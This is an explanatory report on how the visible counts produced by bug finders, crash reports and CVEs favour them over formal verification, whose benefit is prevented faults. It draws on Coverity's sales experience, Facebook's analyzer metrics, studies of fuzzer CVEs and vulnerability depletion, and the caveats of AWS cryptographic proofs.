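# Visible bugs and invisible assurance: how measurement shapes the adoption of verification tools

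## Bug finders, verifiers and what each reports

Programmers have built two families of tools to deal with mistakes in programs. A bug finder searches a program for faults, without guaranteeing that it will find them all. A verifier tries to prove that a program satisfies a stated property in every possible run. Verifiers belong to formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies mathematical proof to programs and their designs.

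An organisation may buy a bug finder or a verifier to make its software safer. A successful bug finder produces a list of faults that a manager can count and a developer can repair, whereas a successful verifier produces a theorem, which gives them nothing to count or repair.

### A function with a fault

The C function below takes a list of numbers and a value x, and returns the number just before x. It adapts an example from *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay that compares tests with proofs.

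```c
int before(int s[], int n, int x) {
    int i = index_of(s, n, x);   /* position of x, or -1 if x is absent */
    if (i == -1) return NONE;
    return s[i - 1];
}
```

Here s is an array, a row of n slots in memory numbered from 0. Given the array 4, 7, 9 and x = 9, the function finds x at position 2 and returns the value at position 1, which is 7. Given x = 4, it finds x at position 0 and reads position −1, which does not exist. C does not automatically check array positions, so the program may carry on with whatever lies next to the array in memory. Writing outside an array is worse. Diffblue's *CProver manual* explains that an attacker can exploit such a write to overwrite the address a function returns to and so run their own code.

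A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The faulty function passes when x = 9 and x = 7. Trying x = 4 triggers the fault, but in plain C it may show up only as an odd return value. Programmers therefore often compile their tests with AddressSanitizer, which makes a program check its own memory accesses as it runs. This makes the program run about half as fast, according to LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool. When the program accesses memory outside the array, it prints an error message and stops with an error code, as LLVM documents, so the programmer sees a crash.

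Other bug finders never run the program. They read its text and look for paths that lead to trouble. On this function such a tool might print a warning like this one, whose wording is invented:

```
line 4: possible read before the start of s
path:   index_of returns 0 -> condition on line 3 is false -> line 4 reads s[-1]
```

The path in a bug finder's report lets a developer trace the fault from its origin without reproducing it. But the tool could also have missed the fault, and its maker never promised that it would find every one.

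A verifier also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, which it then tries to prove the program satisfies. For `before`, the simplest useful specification is that every array access falls inside the array. In the newsletter essay, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, fails to prove this for a version of the function and reports "index out of range" at the faulty line.

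On line 4 the search has succeeded, so 0 ≤ i < n. The specification also requires position i − 1 to lie inside the array, which means 0 ≤ i − 1 < n. When i = 0 and n is at least 1, the first condition holds but the second does not. Searching for x = 4 in the array 4, 7, 9 gives i = 0, so this input is a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the specification.

### After the repair

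The essay's repair treats the array as a circle, so that the last number counts as standing before the first. In C it takes one new line, placed just before the final `return`:

```c
    if (i == 0) return s[n - 1];
```

Now the test with x = 4 returns 9 and passes. AddressSanitizer and the bug finder that reads the source code report nothing. The verifier proves the bounds and finds no values that break the specification. The old line now runs only when 1 ≤ i < n, so i − 1 is between 0 and n − 2. The new line runs only when x is at position 0, so the array has at least one slot and position n − 1 exists.

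A passed test, a bug finder's empty report and a finished proof look much alike on the screen. An example run published by HASLab, a Portuguese research laboratory, shows how little a finished proof prints: "0 of 1 failed", then "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The test covers one input and the bug finder's empty report guarantees nothing, while the proof covers every array and every x. An analysis is called sound for a class of bugs if, when it reports none, there are none, provided its stated assumptions hold. One assumption here is that `index_of` returns a position inside the array or −1. In the newsletter essay's case, Dafny's standard library happened to state such a property for its own search function. Without it, Dafny would have flagged the access as a possible error even in correct code.

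A false negative is a real bug that a tool does not report, like the fault that the tests with x = 9 and x = 7 missed. A false positive is a report of a bug that cannot occur. In the essay, one appeared after the repair, when a fuller specification also described which number the function should return. Dafny reported a new "index out of range" where the specification mentioned the last element, since an empty array has no last element. An array in which the function has just found x cannot be empty, but Dafny could not derive this without extra hints from the programmer.

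The essay concludes from this that a test may miss a real bug but never raises a false alarm, whereas a prover may raise false alarms but never misses a real bug. This is a fair first approximation, but a test with a wrong expected answer will produce a false positive, and bug finders that analyze program text can produce both kinds of error.

The fuller specification had a worse defect. It required x to be the first number in the array whenever the returned number equals the last. For the array 1, 5, 8, 5 with x = 8, the function correctly returns 5. Because the last number is also 5, the specification requires the array to begin with 8, but it begins with 1. Dafny rejected the proof, and the essay's author understood why only while checking the essay for errors. A proof establishes that a program conforms to its specification, which may itself be wrong.

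The bounds proof above doesn't show that `before` returns the right number, but it rules out a whole class of dangerous faults. This is also evidence against the essay's view, which comes close to treating verification as all or nothing, that a little testing may find a true bug while a little verification yields hardly anything. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne calls such limited proofs partial verification and thinks they are worthwhile in ordinary software, where he considers full proofs too expensive. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting function never loops forever or writes out of bounds without proving that it always sorts.

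### Presence and absence

The best-known remark on the limits of testing is Edsger Dijkstra's observation in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He offered it as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its owner still wants every one to be right, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will come up. Sampling leaves whole classes of critical cases untried. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box. One has to look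 at its structure, as the reasoning about i and n did for `before`.

Larger programs are less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p<sup>N</sup>. For a thousand components at 99% each, that is about one chance in 23,000.

Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew this. Exhaustive testing can show that a function with few enough inputs is correct. Testing can also complete a proof. The inputs to the repaired `before` fall into three groups: x is absent, x comes first, or x comes later. If a programmer proves that a correct result for one member of a group guarantees correct results for the rest, three tests are enough to show that the function is correct, though testing cannot supply the proof about the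 groups.

### One engine for both purposes

Bug finders and verifiers differ in how they are used, and a single engine can serve as both. One example is CBMC, a widely documented tool for C programs. As Diffblue describes it, CBMC translates the program into a logical formula, combines the formula with the property to check, and passes the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, the solver either finds such values, which amount to a counterexample, or establishes that there are none.

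*Running cbmc*, a tutorial, shows a counterexample for a program with a two-slot array and a loop that runs one iteration too many. CBMC checks the array access against both bounds, and only the upper bound check fails. It then prints a six-step trace: arbitrary starting values for the array, an assignment to i and to the array in each of the first two iterations, and i = 2, where the access goes out of bounds. The trace comes from a failed proof, but a developer can use it exactly as if a bug finder had produced it.

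Whether CBMC acts as a verifier or only as a bug finder depends on the program's loops. CBMC writes out a loop's iterations one after another, up to some limit. If the limit is too low, it examines only the beginning of longer runs. Diffblue gives the example of a program that acquires and releases a lock inside a loop with no useful upper limit. CBMC finds no bug with one iteration written out, which is a false negative, because with two it finds a run that breaks the program's rules. Diffblue describes the tool in this mode as fit only for bug hunting.

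A user can also have CBMC check that the limit is high enough. For a search through a sorted array of 16 numbers, CBMC proves that six rounds are enough, so the result is a real proof that every access stays in bounds. The Waterloo slides warn that for larger systems, a sufficient limit is often impractical to find or use. According to the manual page for Debian's *cbmc* package, the tool either produces a trace of a violation or proves that no violation can happen within a given number of loop rounds.

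In `before`, the loop is in `index_of`, which searches the array. CBMC would typically prove the bounds for arrays up to a chosen length, while Dafny can use the stated property of `index_of` to prove them for arrays of any length.

### Crash reports and CVEs

When a program fails in use or under test, people usually first see a crash report. The program itself, the operating system or a checker such as AddressSanitizer produces this record, and no authority has to approve it. In an example from a guide by UNSW, an Australian university, the first line gives the type of fault (an illegal position in a local array) and the memory address, and the next line shows that the program was writing four bytes at the time. A report may also include a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the fault.

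A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities. The non-profit MITRE launched the catalogue in 1999, with sponsorship from the US government and oversight by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. MITRE shares the work of issuing numbers with CVE Numbering Authorities, of which CISA (2025) counted more than 460. Many of these authorities supply the products in which the vulnerabilities are found. Others are open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties.

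The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the authority whose remit fits best, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another authority to assign the number. A vulnerability must be exploitable and harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the fault in `before` would not get a number merely by existing. Products that shared the faulty function would share one number, but products with separately written versions of the mistake should each get their own. Conventions like these make the count a rough measure. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports a new CISA framework for improving the data as volumes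 rise.

If `before` ships with its bug in a popular product and a researcher finds a way to exploit it, there will probably be a crash report, a dated CVE entry, and a fix that the vendor can announce. If a programmer instead proves the bounds before release, customers see no crash and no CVE is issued. The CVE Program instructs its numbering authorities to assign numbers to vulnerabilities, not fixes, and it has no category for a vulnerability that never existed. The programmer may have done the more valuable work, but to show it she would have to establish what would have happened without her.

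The measurement asymmetry is the difference between bug finding, whose output people can count, and proof, whose benefit is that some events don't happen. This report examines the claim that the asymmetry makes it easier to credit tools for bugs found than for bugs prevented, and so affects which tools organisations buy and which they keep.

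## How found bugs become numbers, and what the numbers miss

Each step in handling a bug can add one to somebody's count. Suppose a company ships a product containing the faulty version of `before`, and a bug finder prints a warning about line 4. A developer decides whether the warning describes a real fault, which programmers call triage. If it does, she opens a ticket, an entry in the company's list of outstanding work. Someone repairs the code and closes the ticket. Because the product has already reached customers, the supplier or an outside researcher may also request a CVE.

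| Step | What people count | Who gains from the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Warnings | The seller of the tool, or a researcher with a paper to publish |
| Triage | Warnings that developers accept as real | The team that runs the tool, since few false positives make it look reliable |
| Ticket | Errors still open | The manager responsible for the code, if the number falls |
| Fix | Reports that developers resolve | The developers, and whoever brought in the tool |
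| Publication | CVEs | The finder, who can cite them as evidence of skill |

None of these counts measures harm avoided. Measuring that would require estimating how often customers would have searched for the first number in an array, and what the program would have done next. Counting fixes comes closest to measuring a benefit, but some fixes fail. Among security fixes in open-source projects, 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way.

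### Selling a bug finder in an afternoon

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe how they turned a university research tool into a commercial bug finder. Their company, Coverity, began selling it in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. The tool reads source code without running it. They gave up soundness so that the tool could skip code that was hard to analyse and report as many serious errors as possible elsewhere.

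Bug counts had shaped the tool from the start. As researchers, the team would write a few checks, run them over several million lines of code (typically the Linux operating system), count the bugs and publish the result. A large program that nobody had checked before always contained some bugs, so if the tool found none, they assumed they had set it up wrongly. They also observed that ten times as much code yields ten times as many bugs, so a high count partly reflects how much code a tool can process.

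To win a customer, Coverity sent a salesperson and an engineer to run the tool on the customer's code. At first they ran it in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, but larger programs later stretched this to two days or more. The engineer had never seen the code, which might be 20 or 30 million lines long. The engineer had no time to pick out the best findings and had to explain any warning that someone at the meeting asked about.

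A trial like this favours a tool that needs little from the customer and reports errors that are easy to explain. Coverity avoided asking for specifications wherever it could, to save manual work. A verifier that needs the customer to write a specification first would have few results by the afternoon, even if it would improve the product more over the following year.

Showing people a bug did not always persuade them that it mattered. In several trials, Coverity's tool found an obvious memory error in important code and the customer asked, "So?" When the Coverity team asked what would happen if the program hit the error, the customer said it would crash and someone would call. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one position past the end of an array, and after a heated argument proposed agreeing to disagree. Coverity learned to invite as many people as possible to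 the results meeting, because a larger audience was more likely to include someone who had suffered from a similar error or who lost bonus pay over errors. One networking company bought the product and laid off 110 people a week later. Some of them suggested a trial to their next employers, which brought Coverity four more sales.

A single bug could also bring publicity. In the X Window System, the software that draws windows on many Unix computers, a missing pair of parentheses let any local user take full control of the machine. Coverity's tool found the bug, and the story appeared on the Fox News website. An engineer had written the check that found it as a quick exercise to learn the tool, and the check went into the product because there was no reason to leave it out.

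Bessey and colleagues also write that the errors a tool misses do not matter commercially, because they "are invisible", but they list exceptions. Some customers planted bugs in their code and asked why the tool had not found them. Many checked whether it caught important bugs from their past. The easiest sale was to a group that a particular bug had hurt the week before, provided the tool found that bug. If it did not, finding hundreds of others made no difference, even though one of them might have caused the next disaster.

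In all these exceptions, the customer already knew about the bug. A buyer can blame a tool for a false negative only after learning of the bug from another source. Even the makers have this problem. A defect in their early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. A tool in that state could easily miss the fault in `before`, and its output would not reveal the omission.

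False positives, by contrast, annoy people immediately. Coverity found that a false-positive rate above 30% easily caused trouble, and it aimed to stay below 20% for its established checks. It usually preferred giving fewer false reports to finding more bugs. For many years it dropped checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. These errors were not very hard to find, but they were hard to explain, and users tended to label any report they did not understand as false. There was a good argument for this policy, since people who stop trusting a tool also ignore its true reports. But it also meant that customers were not warned about real errors, and most would never have known.

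### When a better tool looks worse

During the trial, a long list of errors is evidence that the tool works. After the sale, the same list becomes a measure of the state of the customer's code, and a manager wants it to get shorter. Bessey and colleagues explain this with two graphs, in which the manager earns a bonus if the number of errors falls over time but not if it rises.

At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff eventually fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone his staff's work, and he wanted to know how Coverity could have missed those errors the first time.

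After the upgrade, the number of open errors on the manager's graph tripled, from about 1,200 to 3,600. If the earlier repairs had held, at most 1,200 of these errors were already known, so at least 2,400 were errors that the older version had not reported. Some may have been false positives or have come from newly written code. But the upgrade itself had not made the program any worse, and the company now knew more about it.

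Customers found ways to keep tool upgrades from making their bug graphs look worse. Some never upgraded, which guaranteed apparent improvement. Others refused to upgrade before a meeting, or upgraded and then went back to the old version. Some upgraded only the checks whose errors they mostly fixed. Many companies refused to upgrade before a release, when a better tool would have been most useful. This was most common at companies that believed in the tool enough to make its results a condition of release.

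Coverity adapted its product to these habits. It tried to keep the set of reported errors from changing by more than 5% with each version. That ruled out classes of analysis techniques, including any that use randomness, because the company could not guarantee that the same errors would appear each time. Customers disliked losing known errors even more than gaining new ones. They knew in theory that they had not bought a verifier, but they were still upset when a few hundred known errors disappeared from the list after an upgrade.

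A company could avoid part of this problem by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same code. Any difference between the two lists of errors would then come from the tool, and the manager could judge the staff against the new starting point. Many of Coverity's customers did something similar when they had more than about 1,000 existing errors. They recorded these as a baseline and fixed only errors that appeared later. Bessey and colleagues consider this more rational than it seems, because changing code that has run undisturbed for years can break it. But a graph that starts from such a baseline can show no errors while the old ones remain in the product.

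### Facebook's measures

Facebook tried to choose counts that better reflected what it wanted from its tools. By 2019 it was running two large source-code analyzers. Infer, which grew out of research on proving programs correct, examined the company's mobile apps and some of its server software. Zoncolan examined more than 100 million lines of code behind the website, tracing data from sources an attacker might control to places where it could do damage.

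Infer's first deployment showed that a list of bugs achieves little by itself. The tool ran once a night on the whole Android app and listed issues. The team checked them by hand and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives, yet the fix rate, the share of a tool's reports that developers resolve, was close to zero.

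The team then moved the same analysis into code review, where colleagues examine a proposed change before it joins the product. Infer posted its reports as comments on the change and, by default, reported only problems the change had introduced. The fix rate rose to over 70%, while the false positive rate stayed the same.

Facebook's developers were less surprised than the team. A report from the nightly list arrived while they were working on something else, so they had to drop one problem and recall the details of another. They might not have written the code, and its author might have left the company. In code review, the report usually reached the person who had just made the mistake and was still thinking about the code. Anyone comparing the two deployments by the number of real bugs they reported could have missed this difference.

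For this reason, Facebook paid attention to what it called the action rate. In code review, an action was a change to the proposed code that made the report go away. In the security team's own work, an action could be a task that a security expert opened for the product's engineers. Facebook made no claims about its true false positive rate, because measuring it would have required people to judge every report while thousands of code changes arrived each day. The action rate was easier to observe, but it measures how developers respond to reports and only indirectly whether the reported faults are dangerous. A developer may rewrite harmless code to remove a comment, or ignore a warning about a serious fault.

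Fix rate is also a poor guide to how much developers value a tool. Infer's analysis of concurrency errors had a fix rate of roughly 50% up to March 2018, lower than that of the earlier general analysis in code review. Developers still said they appreciated its reports, because concurrency errors are hard to track down by other means. An engineer on Facebook's Android app credited the tool with making it feasible to run parts of the news feed in parallel.

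Zoncolan's action rate was above 80%. Facebook also calculated that Zoncolan had detected 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or the bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The company rated each vulnerability from 1 to 5 and called those at 3 or above severe, so the figure partly reflects potential harm. But it excludes any bug that Zoncolan, the reviewers and the outside researchers all missed.

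Facebook did look for false negatives, recording a missed bug whenever a security review, bounty report or incident turned up a vulnerability of a kind Zoncolan was supposed to detect. It had observed about 11 over more than two years, some caused by defects in Zoncolan and others by gaps in its model of the code. Few of Coverity's customers could have made such a serious attempt to count what a tool misses. However, the count depends on how hard people look for bugs by other means. A company that cancelled its security reviews and bug bounty would probably observe fewer missed bugs, and its tool would appear to have improved.

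### CVEs as a score

Researchers outside companies often measure bug finders by the CVEs they produce. This is common in research on fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes and other faults. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 59 claimed at least one CVE, for a total of 662. The team picked 35 of the 59 at random and checked what had happened to their 339 CVEs.

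Only 145 of these CVEs, or 43%, were valid and had led the software's maintainers to fix or at least acknowledge the bug. The maintainers had ignored another 69, or 20%. A further 37, or 11%, were invalid, for example because they duplicated another entry or because the maintainers did not consider the reported behaviour a bug. The remaining 88, or 26%, were still marked as reserved, which means that they had a number but no public details. If all the reserved entries proved valid and were acknowledged, the 43% would rise to 69%.

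The papers that claimed the most CVEs seem to have made the least reliable claims. In 18 of the 35 papers, every CVE had been fixed, but these papers claimed only 67 in total, an average of fewer than four each. The other 17 papers claimed 272, an average of 16 each, and only 78 of those were valid and acknowledged. Some of the rest were reserved entries that may still prove valid. Even so, ranking the papers by number of CVEs would have tended to put the less reliable claims at the top.

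An ignored report may still describe a real bug. Maintainers often ignored memory leaks in programs that run briefly on a user's own machine, because outside attackers can't reach them and the memory is freed when the program ends. In 14 cases, the researchers had reported bugs in projects that had been abandoned years before or had hardly any users. The maintainer of yasm, an assembler, had moved on to other work and only occasionally accepted fixes from others. Researchers usually described the bug without sending a fix, so these bugs stayed in the program, though the researchers could still cite the CVEs.

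One bug can also receive several CVE numbers, despite the CVE Program's rules. Schloegel and colleagues found six CVEs that referred to the same bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine. Its maintainers had never acknowledged the bug. The six were among 26 CVEs that a 2020 paper had presented as evidence for MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory.

The same paper compared fuzzers by "unique crashes", which AFL, a widely used fuzzer, counts automatically. AFL treats two crashes as different if the program took different routes to reach them, so it can count the same bug several times. Schloegel and colleagues reran the comparison on three programs and traced the crashes to their causes. MemLock produced significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but they came from only three bugs, while AFL found four.

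Schloegel and colleagues attribute the doubtful CVEs to the pressure on researchers to show that a new fuzzer has an effect in the real world. A longer list helps the researcher, but users receive alarms about vulnerabilities that do not threaten them, and maintainers have to read the reports. One maintainer coined the phrase "fuzzer fake CVEs" for the reports he was getting. Similar fuzzer reports appeared to flood the public bug list of mjs, a project that had not been updated in two years. Maintainers who have seen many such reports become less willing to accept the next one, which may be serious. Each inflated list also raises the number that reviewers expect from the next paper.

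These findings concern academic fuzzing, where authors choose their own targets and report their own results. The rate of invalid entries may well be lower in the CVE catalogue as a whole. But the findings show that a CVE number alone is weak evidence that a tool made anyone safer. A better measure for a research paper would be the number of distinct bugs that maintainers confirmed and fixed in software that people use.

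### Does fixing bugs leave fewer to find?

Even if every CVE described a real vulnerability and led to a sound repair, how much safer each repair made the software would depend on how many vulnerabilities remained. Removing 50 vulnerabilities makes an attacker's work much harder if there were 100 to begin with, but hardly affects it if there were 100,000.

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, announced a paper on this problem in January 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considers a researcher who finds a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the supplier publishes a fix. Attackers learn about the vulnerability from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix, at a total cost of C<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet and nobody ever finds it again, there is no cost. But an attacker may find it too. He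 can then exploit it in secret, at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. Let p<sub>r</sub> be the probability that this happens. Reporting the vulnerability lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

p<sub>r</sub> × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>.

For example, if secret exploitation costs a quarter as much as public exploitation, the inequality holds only when p<sub>r</sub> is above 80%. Rescorla assumes anyone who rediscovers the vulnerability is an attacker, which makes reporting look better.

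p<sub>r</sub> depends on the size of the stock of vulnerabilities. If a program contains V<sub>all</sub> vulnerabilities, people find V<sub>found</sub> of them during its lifetime, and each is equally likely to be found next, then p<sub>r</sub> is at most V<sub>found</sub> / V<sub>all</sub>. Nobody can observe V<sub>all</sub>, but the rate of discovery provides some evidence about it. If a program starts with N vulnerabilities and each remaining one has the same chance b of discovery per unit of time, the expected rate of discovery after time t is N × b × e<sup>−bt</sup>. This rate falls as the stock shrinks. A rate that stays level would suggest a stock so large that the discoveries barely reduce it.

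Rescorla looked for such a fall in a public database of vulnerabilities. He fitted lines and exponential curves to the data for each of four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106), and found no significant downward trend in any of them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Using all the data at once, and ignoring biases that exaggerate depletion, he estimated that half the vulnerabilities would be found in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that there was no depletion.

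Rescorla argued that so much effort spent finding vulnerabilities ought to have a measurable effect, and he could not find one, though he did not claim to have proved that the work is useless. He suggested shifting some of the effort to better ways of recovering from vulnerabilities and installing fixes. His argument was mainly about publishing new examples of familiar kinds of vulnerability, and he accepted that research into new kinds, or into automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile.

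Whelan (2004), in *RE: Paper announcement*, a reply on the security mailing list Bugtraq, compared this reasoning to a sailor on a leaking ship who sees that bailing has not lowered the water and turns to trimming the sails instead. A steady water level does not show that bailing is useless, since the ship might have sunk without it. This is a good objection to judging security by the total number of vulnerabilities reported each year, because programmers keep adding new ones. It works less well against Rescorla's main test, which followed individual releases. A release has a fixed stock of vulnerabilities on the day it ships, and if repairs add no new ones, as he assumed, nothing replaces those that are fixed.

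*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, gave a stronger reply because it used better data. Rescorla's database did not record when a vulnerability had entered a program, so he estimated this from the oldest version listed as affected. Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority, and traced each vulnerability through the project's record of code changes. Their study covered the seven and a half years after the release of version 2.3 in May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were present at the start.

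Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, about 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. In a statistical model that fitted the data, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end. By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 of the original 129 or so undiscovered.

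This is evidence of depletion, though the depletion was slow. Half of the old vulnerabilities reported during the study took at least 2.6 years to come to light. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, had predicted a faster decline from a smaller set of data. Ozment later added a note saying that the new analysis should replace the old one, since depletion began later and proceeded more slowly than he had thought. The researchers had also chosen a system in which they expected to see a decline. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed none, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either, but a decline in OpenBSD does not imply that those projects would show one too.

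Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study of OpenBSD to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. The rate in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend, so the improvement seems to come from repairing old code, and developers are not necessarily writing safer code than before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the most recent releases may look better than they are because people have had less time to find their vulnerabilities.

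Together, these studies make it hard to argue that repairs never reduce the stock of vulnerabilities. They don't establish whether the reduction is large enough to justify the effort, because that also depends on how often attackers would have found the same vulnerabilities. Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

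Vulnerabilities found by AI systems offer a little evidence on this point. In 2026, OpenAI gave the security firm Trail of Bits access to its models to search open-source software, including dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in many home routers. OpenAI's Codex Security reportedly found, independently, vulnerable patterns matching four of six dnsmasq CVEs that the project later fixed in a single release. This figure counts matches with known vulnerabilities, so adding it to a total of new discoveries would count the same bugs twice. It also doesn't measure harm avoided. But it does suggest that independent searches can overlap a great deal. If attackers' searches overlap with defenders' to the same degree, p<sub>r</sub> is higher than Rescorla feared, and finding and fixing these bugs is worth more. One program and six CVEs are too few to establish whether they do.

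### Counting bugs without counting the search

All the studies of depletion share a weakness, because the number of vulnerabilities people report depends on how hard they look as well as on how many there are. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem, because vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. The fall from 58 reports to 28 might mean that the remaining vulnerabilities had become harder to find, or that people had lost interest in old code.

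Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, compared the number of vulnerability fixes with the number of people contributing them. If vulnerabilities were becoming rarer and harder to fix, the time between fixes should lengthen. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, 66 for the Apache web server, and 21 for Tomcat, a related program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of contributors rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more reports may have drawn in more people. Either way, a change in the number of fixes does not by itself show that the quality of the code has changed.

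A project can even report more vulnerabilities because it is improving. In 2014, the notorious Heartbleed bug was found in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. By the end of 2016, the project was making three times as many code changes each month as before. It had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and its code had become considerably less complex. A count of known vulnerabilities would have made OpenSSL look safer before Heartbleed, when fewer people were examining its code.

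These counts miss some of the most useful work. Before version 2.2 of OpenBSD, its developers audited the system's security extensively and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. Ozment and Schechter began their study with version 2.3 partly because earlier records were incomplete. The developers also added safeguards, such as placing data at unpredictable positions in memory, that make a vulnerability less damaging when an attacker exploits it. Vulnerability counts don't reflect this protection, because a vulnerability that does less damage still counts as one when somebody reports it.

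## What a proof delivers and why it leaves nothing to count

A customer who pays for a proof receives a theorem, usually as a set of files that a computer can recheck. The theorem is that a mathematical model of the program satisfies a specification, as long as certain assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the program's surroundings hold. The theorem adds no warnings, tickets or CVEs to anybody's list, and most customers can't read it themselves.

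### The theorem and its conditions

*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues, describes how staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Galois, a company that does formal methods work for clients, verified two routines in AWS LibCrypto, the encryption library AWS maintains for its own applications. The routines are AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data, and SHA-384, which reduces data to a 384-bit fingerprint. The code derives from OpenSSL and remains very similar to it, so nearly everyone on the internet depends on these routines or close relatives of them.

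The team wrote the specification in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. A tool called SAW then translated the C code and processor instructions into mathematical expressions that give each output in terms of the inputs. This step succeeds only if the program is free of errors such as reading outside an array. SAW compared these expressions with the specification and proved that they always agree. Galois' slides on the project, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2023), call this "just fancy testing". The proof establishes almost the same statement as a test, but for all inputs.

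"All" here means all inputs of the sizes the team chose. SAW needs a fixed number of bytes, so the team picked sizes that exercise every branch of the code. The theorem also depends on SAW's model of the processor. If the model describes an instruction wrongly, the program can fail even if the proof is valid. The team did not try to prove that AES is hard to break, or that an attacker cannot learn a key from side channels, such as the time a computation takes.

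As the project later grew to cover more algorithms, its proofs gained more conditions. As of May 2024, AWS defined 25 named caveats for the proofs and attached two more to its signature algorithm without defining them. AWS assumes that the functions that allocate and free memory work correctly. The AES-GCM proofs cover only data in whole blocks of 16 bytes. Where different tools verified neighbouring pieces of code, AWS assumes that their results fit together. The proofs apply to the output of particular versions of the Clang compiler on particular families of processors, or to any compiler that produces equivalent code. They also require the compiler not to merge 17 functions into the code that calls them.

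Many of these assumptions are probably true, like the assumption in the proof about `before` that `index_of` returns a valid position or −1. But if any of them is false, the software can fail without contradicting the theorem.

### How the caveats disappear

In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds of Galois says the LibCrypto list had "30 or 40 different caveats". Galois discussed them with the client rather than hand over a formal statement that might run to a thousand lines. The discussion worked better than other explanations Dodds had tried, but it took a lot of time and needed a client with technical staff to spare. Even specialists often rely on a summary. Dodds has not studied the formal model behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, in detail, and he guesses that most of its users haven't either.

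The list then passes through the client's organisation. Galois gives the engineers technical results with technical caveats. The engineers simplify both for the chief technology officer, who passes on simplified results without caveats. The public relations team then announces that "Galois has shown there are NO BUGS IN OUR SYSTEM". Dodds does not think anyone in this chain is being deceptive, since at each step a more technical person gives a reasonable explanation to a less technical one.

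His chain is a caricature, but published descriptions of real proofs are shortened in the same way. On the library's main page, AWS replaces the list with a note that the algorithms "have been verified on certain platforms with caveats". When Galois announced the first results, it wrote that "everyone who was using the code already is now using verified code", though it added that it had verified only parts of the library. For an earlier Amazon library, Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* describes the work as a process that "mathematically rules out flaws" in core components. Readers who remember only these sentences will expect more than the theorems provide.

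Someone who hears only that a client's code is "verified" also cannot tell how much the client has bought. Galois proved one version of LibCrypto's core theorems for fixed key sizes and another for keys of any size. The two versions looked extremely similar, but the more general one took nearly as much work again.

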